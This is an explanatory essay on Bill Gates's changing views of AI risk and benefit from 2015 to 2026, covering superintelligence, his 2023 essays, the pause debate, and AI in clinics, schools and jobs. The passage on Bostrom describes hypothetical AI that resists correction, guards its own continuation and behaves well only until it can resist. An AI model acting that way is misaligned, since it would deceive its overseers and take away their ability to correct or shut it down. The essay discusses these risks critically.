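# Bill Gates on the risks and benefits of AI, 2015 to 2026

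## Who is Gates in the AI debate, and what did he say before his 2023 essays?

Bill Gates, born in 1955, is an American programmer, businessman and philanthropist. He co-founded the software company Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation, a charity that works mainly on health and poverty. He has spoken publicly about the uses and dangers of AI for more than a decade, and his view has changed. In 2015 he was worried about superintelligence. In 2023 he argued that the risks were real but manageable. In August 2026 he wrote that the world has no plan for AI, and told interviewers that governments should require monitoring of any model that could help someone engineer a new disease.

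Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Loss of control means AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend, in ways people cannot stop or correct. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its rival Anthropic's Claude are both built on such models. Gates was already worried about superintelligence in 2015, years before language models were very useful.

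### Career, access and money

Gates founded Microsoft with Paul Allen in 1975. He was chief executive until 2000 and chairman until 2014, and he left the board in 2020, according to TechFinitive's *Does Bill Gates own Microsoft?* Since 2008 he has worked full time on giving his money away. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), he describes software and philanthropy as the only two jobs he has ever had and says both affect how he sees AI. He gets excited by a good demonstration, as programmers do, and then asks what the technology could do for a clinic in a poor country.

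OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In his March 2023 essay, *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates writes that he had been meeting with its team since 2016. He did not at first see it as a good investment. When Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, Gates was still on Microsoft's board, and the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, remembers him saying "you're going to burn this billion dollars". *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion, and that a restructuring in October 2025 gave it 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. Nadella's story makes Nadella look good, but it fits what Gates says about himself. In 2026 Gates told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that he "did not expect that a statistical machine would essentially learn to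 read".

Gates kept working with Microsoft after he left its board. In 2024 Business Insider interviewed current and former Microsoft executives and reported that he advised Nadella on AI strategy, reviewed products, recruited senior people and stayed involved in the OpenAI partnership. One executive said that Nadella and the leadership team "lean on Gates very significantly", according to Quartz's summary of the report.

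Gates also had a financial stake in AI through his Microsoft shares. In April 2023, a month after his essay, he owned around 1% of the company, or 103 million shares. Fortune (2023) calculated that he gained $2 billion in a single day when hopes for AI products raised the stock price. At that day's price, his shares were worth about $30 billion. The foundation's trust, which is separate from his own holdings, sold its last 7.7 million Microsoft shares in early 2026, when they were worth roughly $3.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Bill Gates's Full Microsoft Exit Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise* (2026). That sale does not show how many shares Gates himself still owns.

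Gates's shareholding matters most for reading his optimism of 2023, which matched his financial interests. His warnings mostly run against them. In a New York Times interview of August 2026, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he conceded that his wealth and his past as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger. A federal court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly under his leadership. He says in his defence that he no longer has the profit incentives of someone running a company, which is true, but a large shareholder has incentives too.

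### The 2015 warning

For most of his career, Gates spoke optimistically about intelligent machines. In his 2013 speech to the Microsoft Research Faculty Summit, he spoke of "a golden age of computer science" and hoped for a powerful software assistant that would help people get things done. He kept that tone through most of his "Ask Me Anything" session on 28 January 2015, when he answered questions from users of the discussion site Reddit. Latin Post's *Bill Gates Reddit ‘Ask Me Anything’* (2015) reports that he told them he would probably have become an AI researcher without Microsoft. He also predicted that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and robots would manage jobs such as picking fruit or moving a hospital patient (Design News, 2015).

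One user then asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people from it. Gates ignored the part about encryption. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* and The Independent both quote the rest of his answer in full. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he wrote. He said machines would first do many jobs for people without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well". A few decades later, he said, the intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, "and some others", and could not see why some people were not concerned.

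This forecast puts the danger a few decades after machines take over a lot of jobs, but Gates did not say when that takeover would begin or how anyone would recognise it. If the first stage began with ChatGPT, the second falls around the middle of the century. The forecast also assumes that people will have time to get used to useful machines before they have to deal with dangerous ones. Gates held that assumption for a long time, and it was only in 2026 that he told GeekWire he had expected loss of control to be a problem for "many years from now" and was no longer convinced.

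### Where the worry came from

Gates gave Reddit users his conclusion but did not explain his reasoning. The most likely source of that reasoning is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Gates recommended the book in March 2015, on stage with Musk at the Boao Forum in China. His 2023 essay lists it among three books that shaped his thinking, though he adds that he does not agree with everything in them.

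Bostrom argues that once a machine is as good as people at designing AI, it can help design a better one, which can do the same in turn, so the step from human level to far beyond it might take decades or days. He also argues that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a more intelligent machine won't necessarily have better aims. Whatever the final goal, some intermediate aims are useful for reaching it, such as staying switched on, keeping the goal unaltered and gathering resources. A machine with a slightly wrong goal therefore has a reason to resist correction, and to behave well while it is still too weak to resist. In Bostrom's famous example, a machine built to make paperclips ends up turning everything in reach, including people, into paperclips, without any malice. If the argument holds, people must work out how to control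 such a machine before they build it, because they may not get a second try.

The risk depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, its makers can learn from the failures of weak systems, and Gates's account, with decades between the stages, allows time for that. The risk also depends heavily on whether AI systems will pursue stable goals at all. If they don't, they would have much less reason to resist correction.

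Many experts disagreed with Gates. Only days earlier, Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft's research arm, had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, as The Week's *Bill Gates* noted. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) was ruder, welcoming Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015". The magazine had questioned several researchers, including Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, both pioneers of the methods behind today's AI. The writer took their shared point to be about timing, since people who struggled to make these systems work at all did not expect superintelligence to sneak up on them. This objection hardly applies to Gates, who had said superintelligence was decades away.

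LeCun's other point was better. He separated intelligence from autonomy, arguing that a system can be very capable and have no drives of its own. Bostrom can reply that a badly chosen goal from its makers is enough to cause the trouble, even if the machine develops no drives. That leaves the question of whether people would build goal-pursuing machines, and they have since gone some way towards doing so with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps on a person's behalf. Bengio later changed his mind and became one of the best-known scientists warning about loss of control.

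### Agreeing and disagreeing with Musk

In January 2015 Musk was the most prominent person who shared Gates's concern about AI. He had just pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a group that funds research on the dangers of AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking was also concerned, and had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence might redesign itself ever faster and surpass humans.

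In March 2016 a Reddit user asked Gates about Musk's and Hawking's calls for regulation. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016), written for the World Economic Forum, reported his reply under a headline that said he agreed with both men. Gates did say he agreed, but he described a different worry. In the transcript of the session, he says that "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence" it creates dangers of power and eventually of control. This danger comes from the machine's owners and could arise even if the machine did exactly as they told it, whereas Hawking's BBC warning was about the machine itself. Gates has continued to hold both worries, and a perfectly obedient AI would resolve only Hawking's. He was open to regulation but unimpressed, saying, "I haven't seen any concrete proposal on how you would do the regulation."

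By September 2017, Gates and Musk no longer agreed on how urgent the danger was. In a joint interview with Nadella for the Wall Street Journal's magazine that month, Gates said that the control problem Musk worried about was not imminent and that people should not panic about it. This was consistent with his Reddit answer, which had put the danger decades away, but the emphasis had plainly shifted. In March 2023, Musk wrote on Twitter that Gates's understanding of AI had been limited when they first met and still was.

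Gates and Musk also differ about who will gain from AI. *Bill Gates predicts A.I. will change the world...* (Hetzner, 2023) contrasts Gates's view that markets will not naturally produce AI that helps the poorest with Musk's promise of an "age of abundance" brought about by robots. Their relationship does not seem to have improved since. When Gates told GeekWire in 2026 that all the AI leaders he knew were privately worried, he described them as "basically everybody but Elon". The remark is probably better evidence of whom Gates talks to than of what Musk thinks.

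Between these exchanges, in March 2019, Gates spoke at the opening of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. He said that few technologies had been both as promising and as dangerous as AI, and gave nuclear energy and nuclear weapons as the earlier example. The comparison works for dual use, since the same physics runs power stations and bombs, but less well for control. Bomb-makers need uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and which inspectors can look for, whereas anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it like any other file.

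### The biology exam

In a 2017 Reddit session, Gates named reading as the AI milestone he was waiting for. He said computers could not read a textbook and pass a test on it because they lacked a way to represent knowledge, according to the World Economic Forum's *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for* (2017).

In mid-2022 Gates challenged OpenAI to train an AI to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test of college-level biology that American students take in high school. The AI had to answer questions that nobody had specifically trained it for. He picked biology because he thought the exam tests critical thinking as well as recall of facts. He expected the work to take two or three years.

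OpenAI's team was ready in September and came to Gates's house to demonstrate the model, an early version of GPT-4, which the company released the following March. (Some accounts call it ChatGPT, but ChatGPT launched that November on an older model.) It answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, then wrote answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert marked the exam and gave it a 5, the highest grade, which Gates equates with an A or A+ in a college course. The people in the room then asked the model, "What do you say to a father with a sick child?" Gates thought its reply was probably better than most of them would have managed. He decided the model was the most important advance since the graphical user interface, the windows and icons that the programmer Charles Simonyi had helped introduce him to in 1980. In 2026 he added a third advance that had shocked him as those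 two had, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

Blind guessing on questions with four options would get about 15 out of 60, so luck does not explain the score, and the result answered the doubt Gates had raised in 2017. It is weaker evidence of a sudden leap, because OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5, was only one grade lower, with a 4 on the same exam. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives that grade, also gives GPT-4 a 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English exams, so the demonstration would have failed if Gates had picked English literature. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam questions during training, but found that this made little difference to the overall results.

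The larger problem is that examiners designed the test for people. A student who gets a 5 in biology can also be relied on in many ways that nobody tests, such as not inventing a hotel when asked for travel advice. The models of early 2023 did invent hotels, as Gates pointed out, and they made arithmetic mistakes. A high mark showed that the model could answer short written questions on a settled subject, but not whether it would perform reliably over a week of real work. The mark also had no bearing on what aims a much stronger system might pursue, which had been Gates's worry in 2015.

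In a Reddit session in January 2023, Gates named AI as the most significant technical breakthrough on the way, Fortune (2023) reported. In February he told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that ChatGPT mattered as much as the invention of the internet and would make office work more efficient by helping with things like letters and invoices. That same month he told Forbes that AI was as important as the personal computer and the internet. Microsoft had announced its latest multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI a few weeks before.

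## Why did Gates argue in 2023 that the risks were manageable?

Gates made his case in two essays on GatesNotes, his own website. *The Age of AI has Begun* came out on 21 March 2023, and *The risks of AI are real but manageable* followed on 11 July. The March essay is mostly about benefits. In July he went through the worries he heard most often. Together the essays rest on four premises:

1. Most problems that AI causes have precedents, and people dealt with those.
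2. AI can help to counter the harms that AI causes.
3. Governments can adapt old laws and pass new ones.
4. Loss of control was no more urgent in 2023 than before the recent advances.

Gates concludes that the risks are real but that he is optimistic about managing them. This conclusion is narrower than the July essay's title suggests, because he limits that essay to risks that are "already present or soon will be" and sets aside any AI that could learn every subject or task. He asks whether people should make "a super AI" at all, but doesn't answer. His argument about superintelligence therefore depends almost entirely on the March essay's claim about urgency.

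"Manageable" also means only that people can manage the risks. Near the end, Gates writes that "we need to move fast." He then says governments must build up expertise and make clear which deepfakes are legal and how to label them. Companies must protect privacy, keep criminals and terrorists from using their models, and tell customers when they are dealing with a machine. He sets no deadlines and does not discuss what happens if governments and companies do none of this. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 he was still calling on governments to build new institutions for AI, so by his own account much of the work remained undone.

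### Five risks and their remedies

Gates starts with deepfakes, fake audio or video made with AI. He imagines a phone message in a child's voice asking for $1,000 to pay kidnappers, and a fake video of a candidate robbing a bank that spreads on election morning. He hopes people will learn to distrust such recordings, as most email users learned to ignore scams from supposed Nigerian princes, and that software will spot the fakes. He mentions a detector from Intel and work at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In his election example, though, detection comes too late for some voters, because news outlets take several hours to prove the video is fake.

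Gates expects AI to help hackers find flaws in software and write more convincing scam messages, using public information about a victim's job and friends. He wants security teams to have the same tools so that they can find the flaws first. He also fears an arms race in cyberweapons between states, and suggests a global body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He mentions bioterrorism only in passing, as a reason not to slow AI development.

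Gates thought AI would affect jobs about as much as the personal computer had and less than the Industrial Revolution had, so he asked governments and employers to support and retrain workers.

His fourth risk is that models make things up and repeat the prejudices in their training text. A model trained mostly on text about male doctors will treat doctors as male. Gates wants developers to build human values and higher-level reasoning into models, and users to check the output. Some researchers thought fabrication was inherent in the method. Gates disagreed, and in March he had predicted that in less than two years developers would largely stop models from inventing hotels and getting sums wrong. He was roughly right about the sums, but fabrication lasted longer, and OpenAI researchers were still publishing explanations of it in September 2025.

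The last risk is that students won't learn to write or think because AI does the work for them. Gates compares this with the arrival of pocket calculators, when some teachers worried that students would stop learning arithmetic and others focused on the thinking behind it. He cites Cherie Shields, an English teacher who used ChatGPT to help her students with outlines and feedback, and suggests that classes fact-check articles written by AI. He also says software can learn to recognise machine-written essays. Nine days after Gates published this, OpenAI withdrew its own detection tool because it was not accurate enough.

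In *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, Henshall (2023) noted that Gates did not discuss the workers in Kenya whom a contractor had paid less than $2 an hour to work on OpenAI's systems. Gates also left out copyright, although the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors had just sued OpenAI and Meta for training models on their books. Both problems arise when companies make AI, and Gates's five risks cover only its use. Henshall added that Gates had "a lot riding on the future of AI" through Microsoft.

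### Cars and second chances

Gates's main precedent is the car. After the first crashes "we didn't ban cars", he writes. People brought in speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws. This is a fair account, but the process was slow. The Ford Model T went on sale in 1908, US federal rules did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, and crashes still kill more than a million people a year worldwide. The example supports Gates's claim that people come out ahead in the end, but it gives little reason to expect rules to arrive quickly, as he says they must for AI.

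Many AI safety researchers have a deeper objection. Cars became safer because people crashed, investigators worked out why, and engineers and legislators changed the cars and the roads. This trial and error only works if enough people survive each error to learn from it and can still change the design. A superintelligent system that escaped control might leave them unable to do either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligence for decades, made this point in TIME eight days after Gates's March essay. He wrote that getting anything right "on the first really critical try" is an extraordinary thing to ask of science or engineering.

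Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, used a different precedent. "Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19," he said in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and he argued for setting up guardrails and institutions before the danger arrives. Neither man was answering Gates directly, but both reject learning safety from accidents, which Gates's car example depends on.

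Gates could reply that weak AI systems will fail first, in small ways, and that engineers can learn from those failures. This is a good reply if strong systems fail in the same ways as weak ones, but Bostrom worried that a capable system might behave well only until it no longer had to.

Nuclear weapons would have been a better precedent for Gates's argument than cars, because governments tried to prevent an all-out nuclear war before one had happened. He uses the nuclear precedent only for cyberweapons, and he credits the nonproliferation regime with having prevented such a war. Deterrence and luck probably did more to prevent it, since the regime limits how many countries get the bomb, and the countries most likely to fight an all-out nuclear war already had it.

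Gates was less sure of the nuclear comparison when he interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2023 for his podcast *Unconfuse Me*. The episode was released in January 2024. In the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *比尔·盖茨对话OpenAI Altman*, Altman proposes rules for only the very largest computing clusters, perhaps five in the world. Their owners would have to accept something like weapons inspectors and test their models successfully during training and again before release. Gates replied that nuclear regulation works on the civilian side because everyone wants to share safety practices, which is not true of weapons. To stop the whole world from doing something dangerous, he said, "you'd almost want global government". Altman thought his scheme was feasible because nearly all the heads of state he had met supported it. He also conceded that smaller systems would still go wrong, in some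 cases "probably pretty badly wrong".

By August 2026, Gates was arguing that AI would have a bigger impact than almost any earlier technological change, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

### Help from AI and from the law

The claim that AI can counter AI is strongest for software. A company can use AI to search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one patch fixes a flaw for everyone who installs it. A parent who hears a child's cloned voice on the phone has no similar chance to prepare. Biological threats are harder still, because nobody can protect people against a new disease as quickly as a company can patch software.

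For loss of control, the equivalent would be to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Henshall compared Gates's thinking with OpenAI's newly announced "superalignment" team, which aimed to do this. But people would have to trust the supervising system, and whether they can trust AI systems is the original problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

Gates's claim about the law also has a precedent, since governments adapted old fraud laws to the internet. But he gave Altman the counterexample of social media. Senators had told Gates that they "blew it on social media" and should do better this time, and he admitted that he was still not sure how to deal with the polarisation it had caused.

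Gates was describing a "Senate Education Session" that he and Altman had attended with about 30 senators. This was probably the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held in September 2023. Schumer said afterwards that all the guests had raised their hands when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, though this did not commit them to any particular law. Gates was pleased with the turnout and said he did not think anyone could do too much to get politicians involved.

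### How urgent was loss of control?

In March 2023 Gates wrote that a machine could "possibly" decide that people are a threat or stop caring about them, but that the problem was "no more urgent today than it was before the AI developments" of the previous few months. He reasoned that AI still could not control the physical world or set its own goals. He thought "strong" AI, able to do everything a human brain can and far faster, might be a decade or a century away, and that the recent breakthroughs had not brought it substantially closer.

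This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Gates had expected OpenAI's team to need two or three years to meet his biology challenge, and they met it in a few months. When a technology arrives much sooner than an informed person expected, that person should usually expect the next stage sooner too. Even a small change in when strong AI is expected matters if it might be only ten years away.

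Gates could avoid this because he considered the new models narrow. ChatGPT, he wrote, was getting better at chat but "can't learn other tasks", and in July he was still writing of "today's purpose-built AIs". Yet the biology exam had impressed him so much because nobody had specifically trained the model for those questions. The model could also write computer code and translate. It was much more general than he allowed, though it was not a general intelligence in his sense.

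His remark about goals is also weaker than it looks, because Bostrom's argument implies that the goals people give a system can be enough to cause trouble. In the same essay, Gates looks forward to personal agents that read their owner's email and handle scheduling and shopping.

Another group of critics thought Gates overrated chatbots. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability with no grasp of meaning. On this view the real dangers are biased output and people's misplaced trust in it, and talk of superintelligence distracts from them. Gates agreed in part, describing the models as a very sophisticated version of the software that suggests the next word in an email. Henshall noted that Gates and Margaret Mitchell, one of Bender's co-authors, both thought worry about the long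 term should not crowd out attention to present harms. Gates disagreed with the sceptics about how far next-word prediction could go, and the performance of later models has supported his view.

### The plateau forecast

In October 2023 Gates also moved towards the sceptics for a while, telling Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau. The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4* reports that he acknowledged "many good people" at OpenAI, including Altman, believed the opposite, and admitted that he could be wrong. He was comparing GPT-5 with the "incredible" jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is a demanding test because that jump took two generations. He still expected cheaper and more reliable models within two to five years, good enough for drug development and health advice.

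The forecast would have helped his case on urgency if it had been right, but he had underestimated these models before. According to The Decoder, he told Forbes in February 2023 that he had not believed OpenAI's approach would scale without explicit symbolic logic, meaning reasoning rules that programmers write by hand. Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024) leads with his remark to Altman, "I was very skeptical."

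The Altman interview also fits badly with the plateau forecast, and the two can't be far apart in time, because Gates recorded the interview before Altman's brief dismissal that November. He told Altman that AI "could improve very rapidly, and there's kind of no upper bound". Perhaps he meant that the current method was near its limit but some later method would not be. He then listed three worries about extremely capable AI. One was that a bad person would control it, a danger he hoped good people with equally powerful systems could limit. Another was that the system itself would take control. He said, "For some reasons, I'm less concerned about that. I'm glad other people are", but did not give the reasons. The third, which puzzled him most, was what people would do with their lives if a machine told him to go and play pickleball because it had malaria eradication covered. He thought it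 very uncertain whether AI would ever become this capable, but said that for the first time the chance of it happening within 20 years was "not zero".

In the same interview, Gates pointed out that the language models of 2023 did the same amount of calculation for every token, a small unit of text such as a word or part of one. (A simple model with N trained numbers needs roughly 2N arithmetic operations per token.) His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. A model asked to prove it would use as much computation on each step as on the word "The". Altman agreed that models would at least need to put more effort into harder problems.

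In 2024 Gates called his answer to this limit metacognition, which Fast Company's *Why Bill Gates believes AI superintelligence will require some self-awareness* explains as a system thinking about its own thinking. A person with a hard problem chooses a strategy, checks whether it is working and tries another if it isn't. Gates thought the models of the day showed genius but didn't work this way. Metacognition interested him more than scaling, which means making models bigger and training them on more data. He told the host of Next Big Idea Club's *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think* that developers had "probably two more turns of the crank on scaling", as transcribed in EDRM's *Bill Gates on the Next 'Big Frontier' of Generative AI*. He thought the extra data would come from video and from text that AI systems generate.

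Gates was right about this gap, and developers soon began to fill it without needing a new kind of machine. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and to find and correct mistakes along the way. Each token still takes about the same amount of computation, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses far more computation on a hard problem than one that answers at once.

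When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many users were disappointed, and Woznicki, in *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago*, credited Gates with predicting this. He deserves some of that credit, because making models bigger was no longer enough by itself and GPT-5 was not the revolution that OpenAI had advertised. But he was wrong to say that generative AI had hit a ceiling. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

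### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The day after Gates's March essay, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Musk and more than 1,000 others signed it. Gates told Reuters that he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges" (Citizen Digital, *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*). He did not understand who could stop, or whether every country would agree to stop. In May he told ABC more bluntly that anyone who pauses only "the good guys" is probably hurting themselves (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*).

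This is a serious argument, and Gates's financial interest in Microsoft does not refute it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers, gave nearly the same reason for not signing. He said that if Americans stopped, people in China wouldn't, and that it would be very hard to check.

In July, however, Gates argued against a broader halt than the letter had proposed. He wrote that nobody should try to keep people "from implementing new developments in AI", because cybercriminals would not stop. NTD's *Bill Gates Opposes Pausing AI Development, Reveals Different Plan* quotes the letter's call for an "AI summer", in which society would enjoy the AI systems it already had and adapt to them. Security teams could therefore have kept using GPT-4 during the pause. The signatories also argued that society had already "hit pause" on other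 technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, whereas Gates's precedents are all technologies that people kept and regulated.

Gates did sign the other public statement of that spring, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include "Bill Gates, Gates Ventures" (his private office), and the centre verified names by email or personal contact. Altman, Hinton and Bengio also signed, as did Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who in 2015 had seen no great risk.

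Someone can sign the statement and still oppose a pause, as Hinton's example shows. A risk can also be a global priority without having become more urgent in the past few months. But six weeks after the statement came out, Gates published an essay on the risks of AI that set aside the risk it described. Neither of his 2023 essays proposes a remedy for that risk.

Gates still treated the question as open in 2024. In February, he said that he would ask a time traveller from the year 2100 how humanity had dealt with AI (Royle, 2024). Later that year he reviewed *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind. Suleyman's remedies, which range from an emergency off switch for AI systems to new global treaties, go well beyond Gates's list of July 2023. In excerpts in BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The 'Three Main Risks'*, Gates called the agenda "appropriately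 ambitious". He warned that readers "might wonder if we can really accomplish all this in time", but still described himself as an optimist.

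## What does Gates expect AI to do for health, schools and work?

Gates expects AI to do more good than harm in poor countries, and job losses to hit rich countries first. He told GeekWire in August 2026 that doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce where the Gates Foundation works. An AI system that supplies some of their expertise helps make up for the shortage there, whereas in a rich country it often competes with someone who already has the job.

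He had made the health part of this case in March 2023. "Many people in those countries never get to see a doctor," he wrote, in a passage PC Gamer quoted. He expected AI to make the health workers they do see more productive. He still thinks markets alone will not direct AI to the poor. In his January 2026 annual letter, he wrote that governments would have to lead in putting AI to use, according to GeekWire.

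Gates is only partly right about markets. A chatbot costs little to copy, and anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use one, so companies reach many poor users without charity. But no company earns much by recording speech in a language whose speakers have little money, or by testing whether a tool helps nurses in a rural clinic. The Gates Foundation pays for such work.

### Clinics, farms and languages

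In *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*, the Italian translation of his August essay, Gates (2026) says the foundation has 19 years left to spend its remaining $200 billion. One of its goals is to halve the number of children who die each year, as the world did between 2000 and 2024. He expects AI to speed up the discovery of vaccines and drugs for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and to help health workers use them. In January 2026, the foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million to Horizon1000, a project to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

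The best evidence for AI in such clinics comes from Nairobi. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, and at OpenAI reported a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. About half the clinicians had a tool that checked their notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal, which they could ignore. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the tool.

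That is a good result for a cheap addition to an ordinary visit, though OpenAI helped evaluate its own product. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they had recovered. Penda had to coach its staff before they paid much attention to the red signals. Every patient in the study saw a trained clinician, so the results provide little evidence about the people in Gates's argument who never see one.

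Gates expects AI's fastest effect in poor countries to be on farming, which he says surprises people. He writes in *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of the August essay, that farmers there rarely get reliable weather forecasts or advice on seeds, soil and disease. He thinks they will soon get better advice than the richest farmers get today, and will "increase their output substantially". In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, with support from a programme backed by the foundation and the United Arab Emirates. This showed that governments can deliver such advice cheaply and on a huge scale. Raising output takes more than advice, because a farmer who learns which seed to plant still has to be able to buy it.

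Language limits these uses of AI because models learn mostly from internet text, which includes very little in most African languages, and because many farmers would rather speak than type. The foundation gave $2.2 million to African Next Voices, a project that recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The foundation wants AI models to work as well in African languages as they do in English.

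### Can AI tutor as well as a person?

In April 2023 Gates told an education conference in San Diego that AI would become "as good a tutor as any human ever could". He expected it to help with reading and writing within 18 months, and with mathematics after that. His favourite example was Khanmigo, a tutor built on GPT-4 that asks students questions and gives them hints instead of answers. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that his foundation has supported, had launched it a month earlier.

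The trials that best test his forecast used other tutors. In 2025 Google and the education company Eedi helped 165 British secondary-school pupils with mathematics by text chat. After help from Google's model, pupils solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% after help from human tutors. The sample was small, and a human tutor checked each message from the model before sending it, though the tutors changed little or nothing in about three-quarters of them. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics students take one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-run class. The students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, but students usually learn more from a private tutor than in a class.

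In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank (2025) ran a six-week after-school programme in which secondary-school students worked with a GPT-4 chatbot while teachers guided them. The students' scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of roughly 62% of students outside the programme. This is a large gain for six weeks, but some of it may have come from the extra lessons rather than the chatbot.

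A trial in Turkey found that the same technology can harm learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 as an aid for mathematics practice with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those who had no chatbot, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers largely removed the harm but did not raise exam scores.

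Gates listed this risk in July 2023 and still worries about it. Education Week's *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education* (2026) quotes him saying AI could lead to "many people learning less". He cites a survey that linked heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking, although a survey can't show whether AI weakens thinking or weaker thinkers use AI more. The Turkish trial would have been better evidence. His remedy is software that explains an idea freely when a student first encounters it, and later withholds the answer while the student works it out.

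His forecast has come roughly true for short lessons with willing students. A good human tutor also gets an unwilling child to turn up and keep trying, and these trials barely tested whether AI can do the same. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than any the researchers used, so they should explain things better, but a bored student can still quit the lesson.

### Agents and electricity

In a November 2023 GatesNotes essay, Gates predicted that within five years people would stop using a different app for each task. Instead, they would tell an AI agent in ordinary language what they wanted, and it would have enough information about them to do it.

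Programmers already work much like this with Claude Code. For everyone else, OpenAI released an agent in July 2025 that could browse websites, fill in forms and prepare slides. But such agents mostly operate existing websites and software on a person's behalf, so they haven't replaced apps. In August 2026, Gates still described the change as yet to come, telling GeekWire, "You won't go to those applications." He said the missing piece was a lasting memory that works across everything a person does. His forecast runs until November 2028 and still looks plausible.

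In June 2024 Gates said data centres would add at most 6% to electricity demand, and probably 2 to 2.5%, and that AI would certainly save more than it used. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use just under 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, which fits his demand figures. Nobody has yet measured the savings he predicted.

### From a robot tax to the end of most jobs

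Gates has worried about automation since at least February 2017, when he proposed a robot tax in an interview with Quartz. He said that a person who does $50,000 worth of factory work pays tax on that income, and that a robot doing the same work should be taxed "at a similar level" (Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). The money could pay for more people to teach children and look after the old. He worried about the speed of the change, but assumed that displaced workers could find other jobs.

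In November 2023 Gates told the comedian Trevor Noah that a three-day working week would probably be fine, since machines could make the food and other goods. By February 2025 he was saying that AI would replace humans "for most things". He made an exception for baseball, which he thought people would want to keep for themselves (Windows Central, *Bill Gates says robots that take your job should pay taxes too*). That August he doubted that even learning to use AI well would keep young people safe in the job market (Coacci, 2025, *AI is coming for entry-level jobs*). In his January 2026 letter he wrote that AI already made software developers "at least twice as efficient" and that warehouse work and phone support would be next, and he again raised the idea of a shorter working week.

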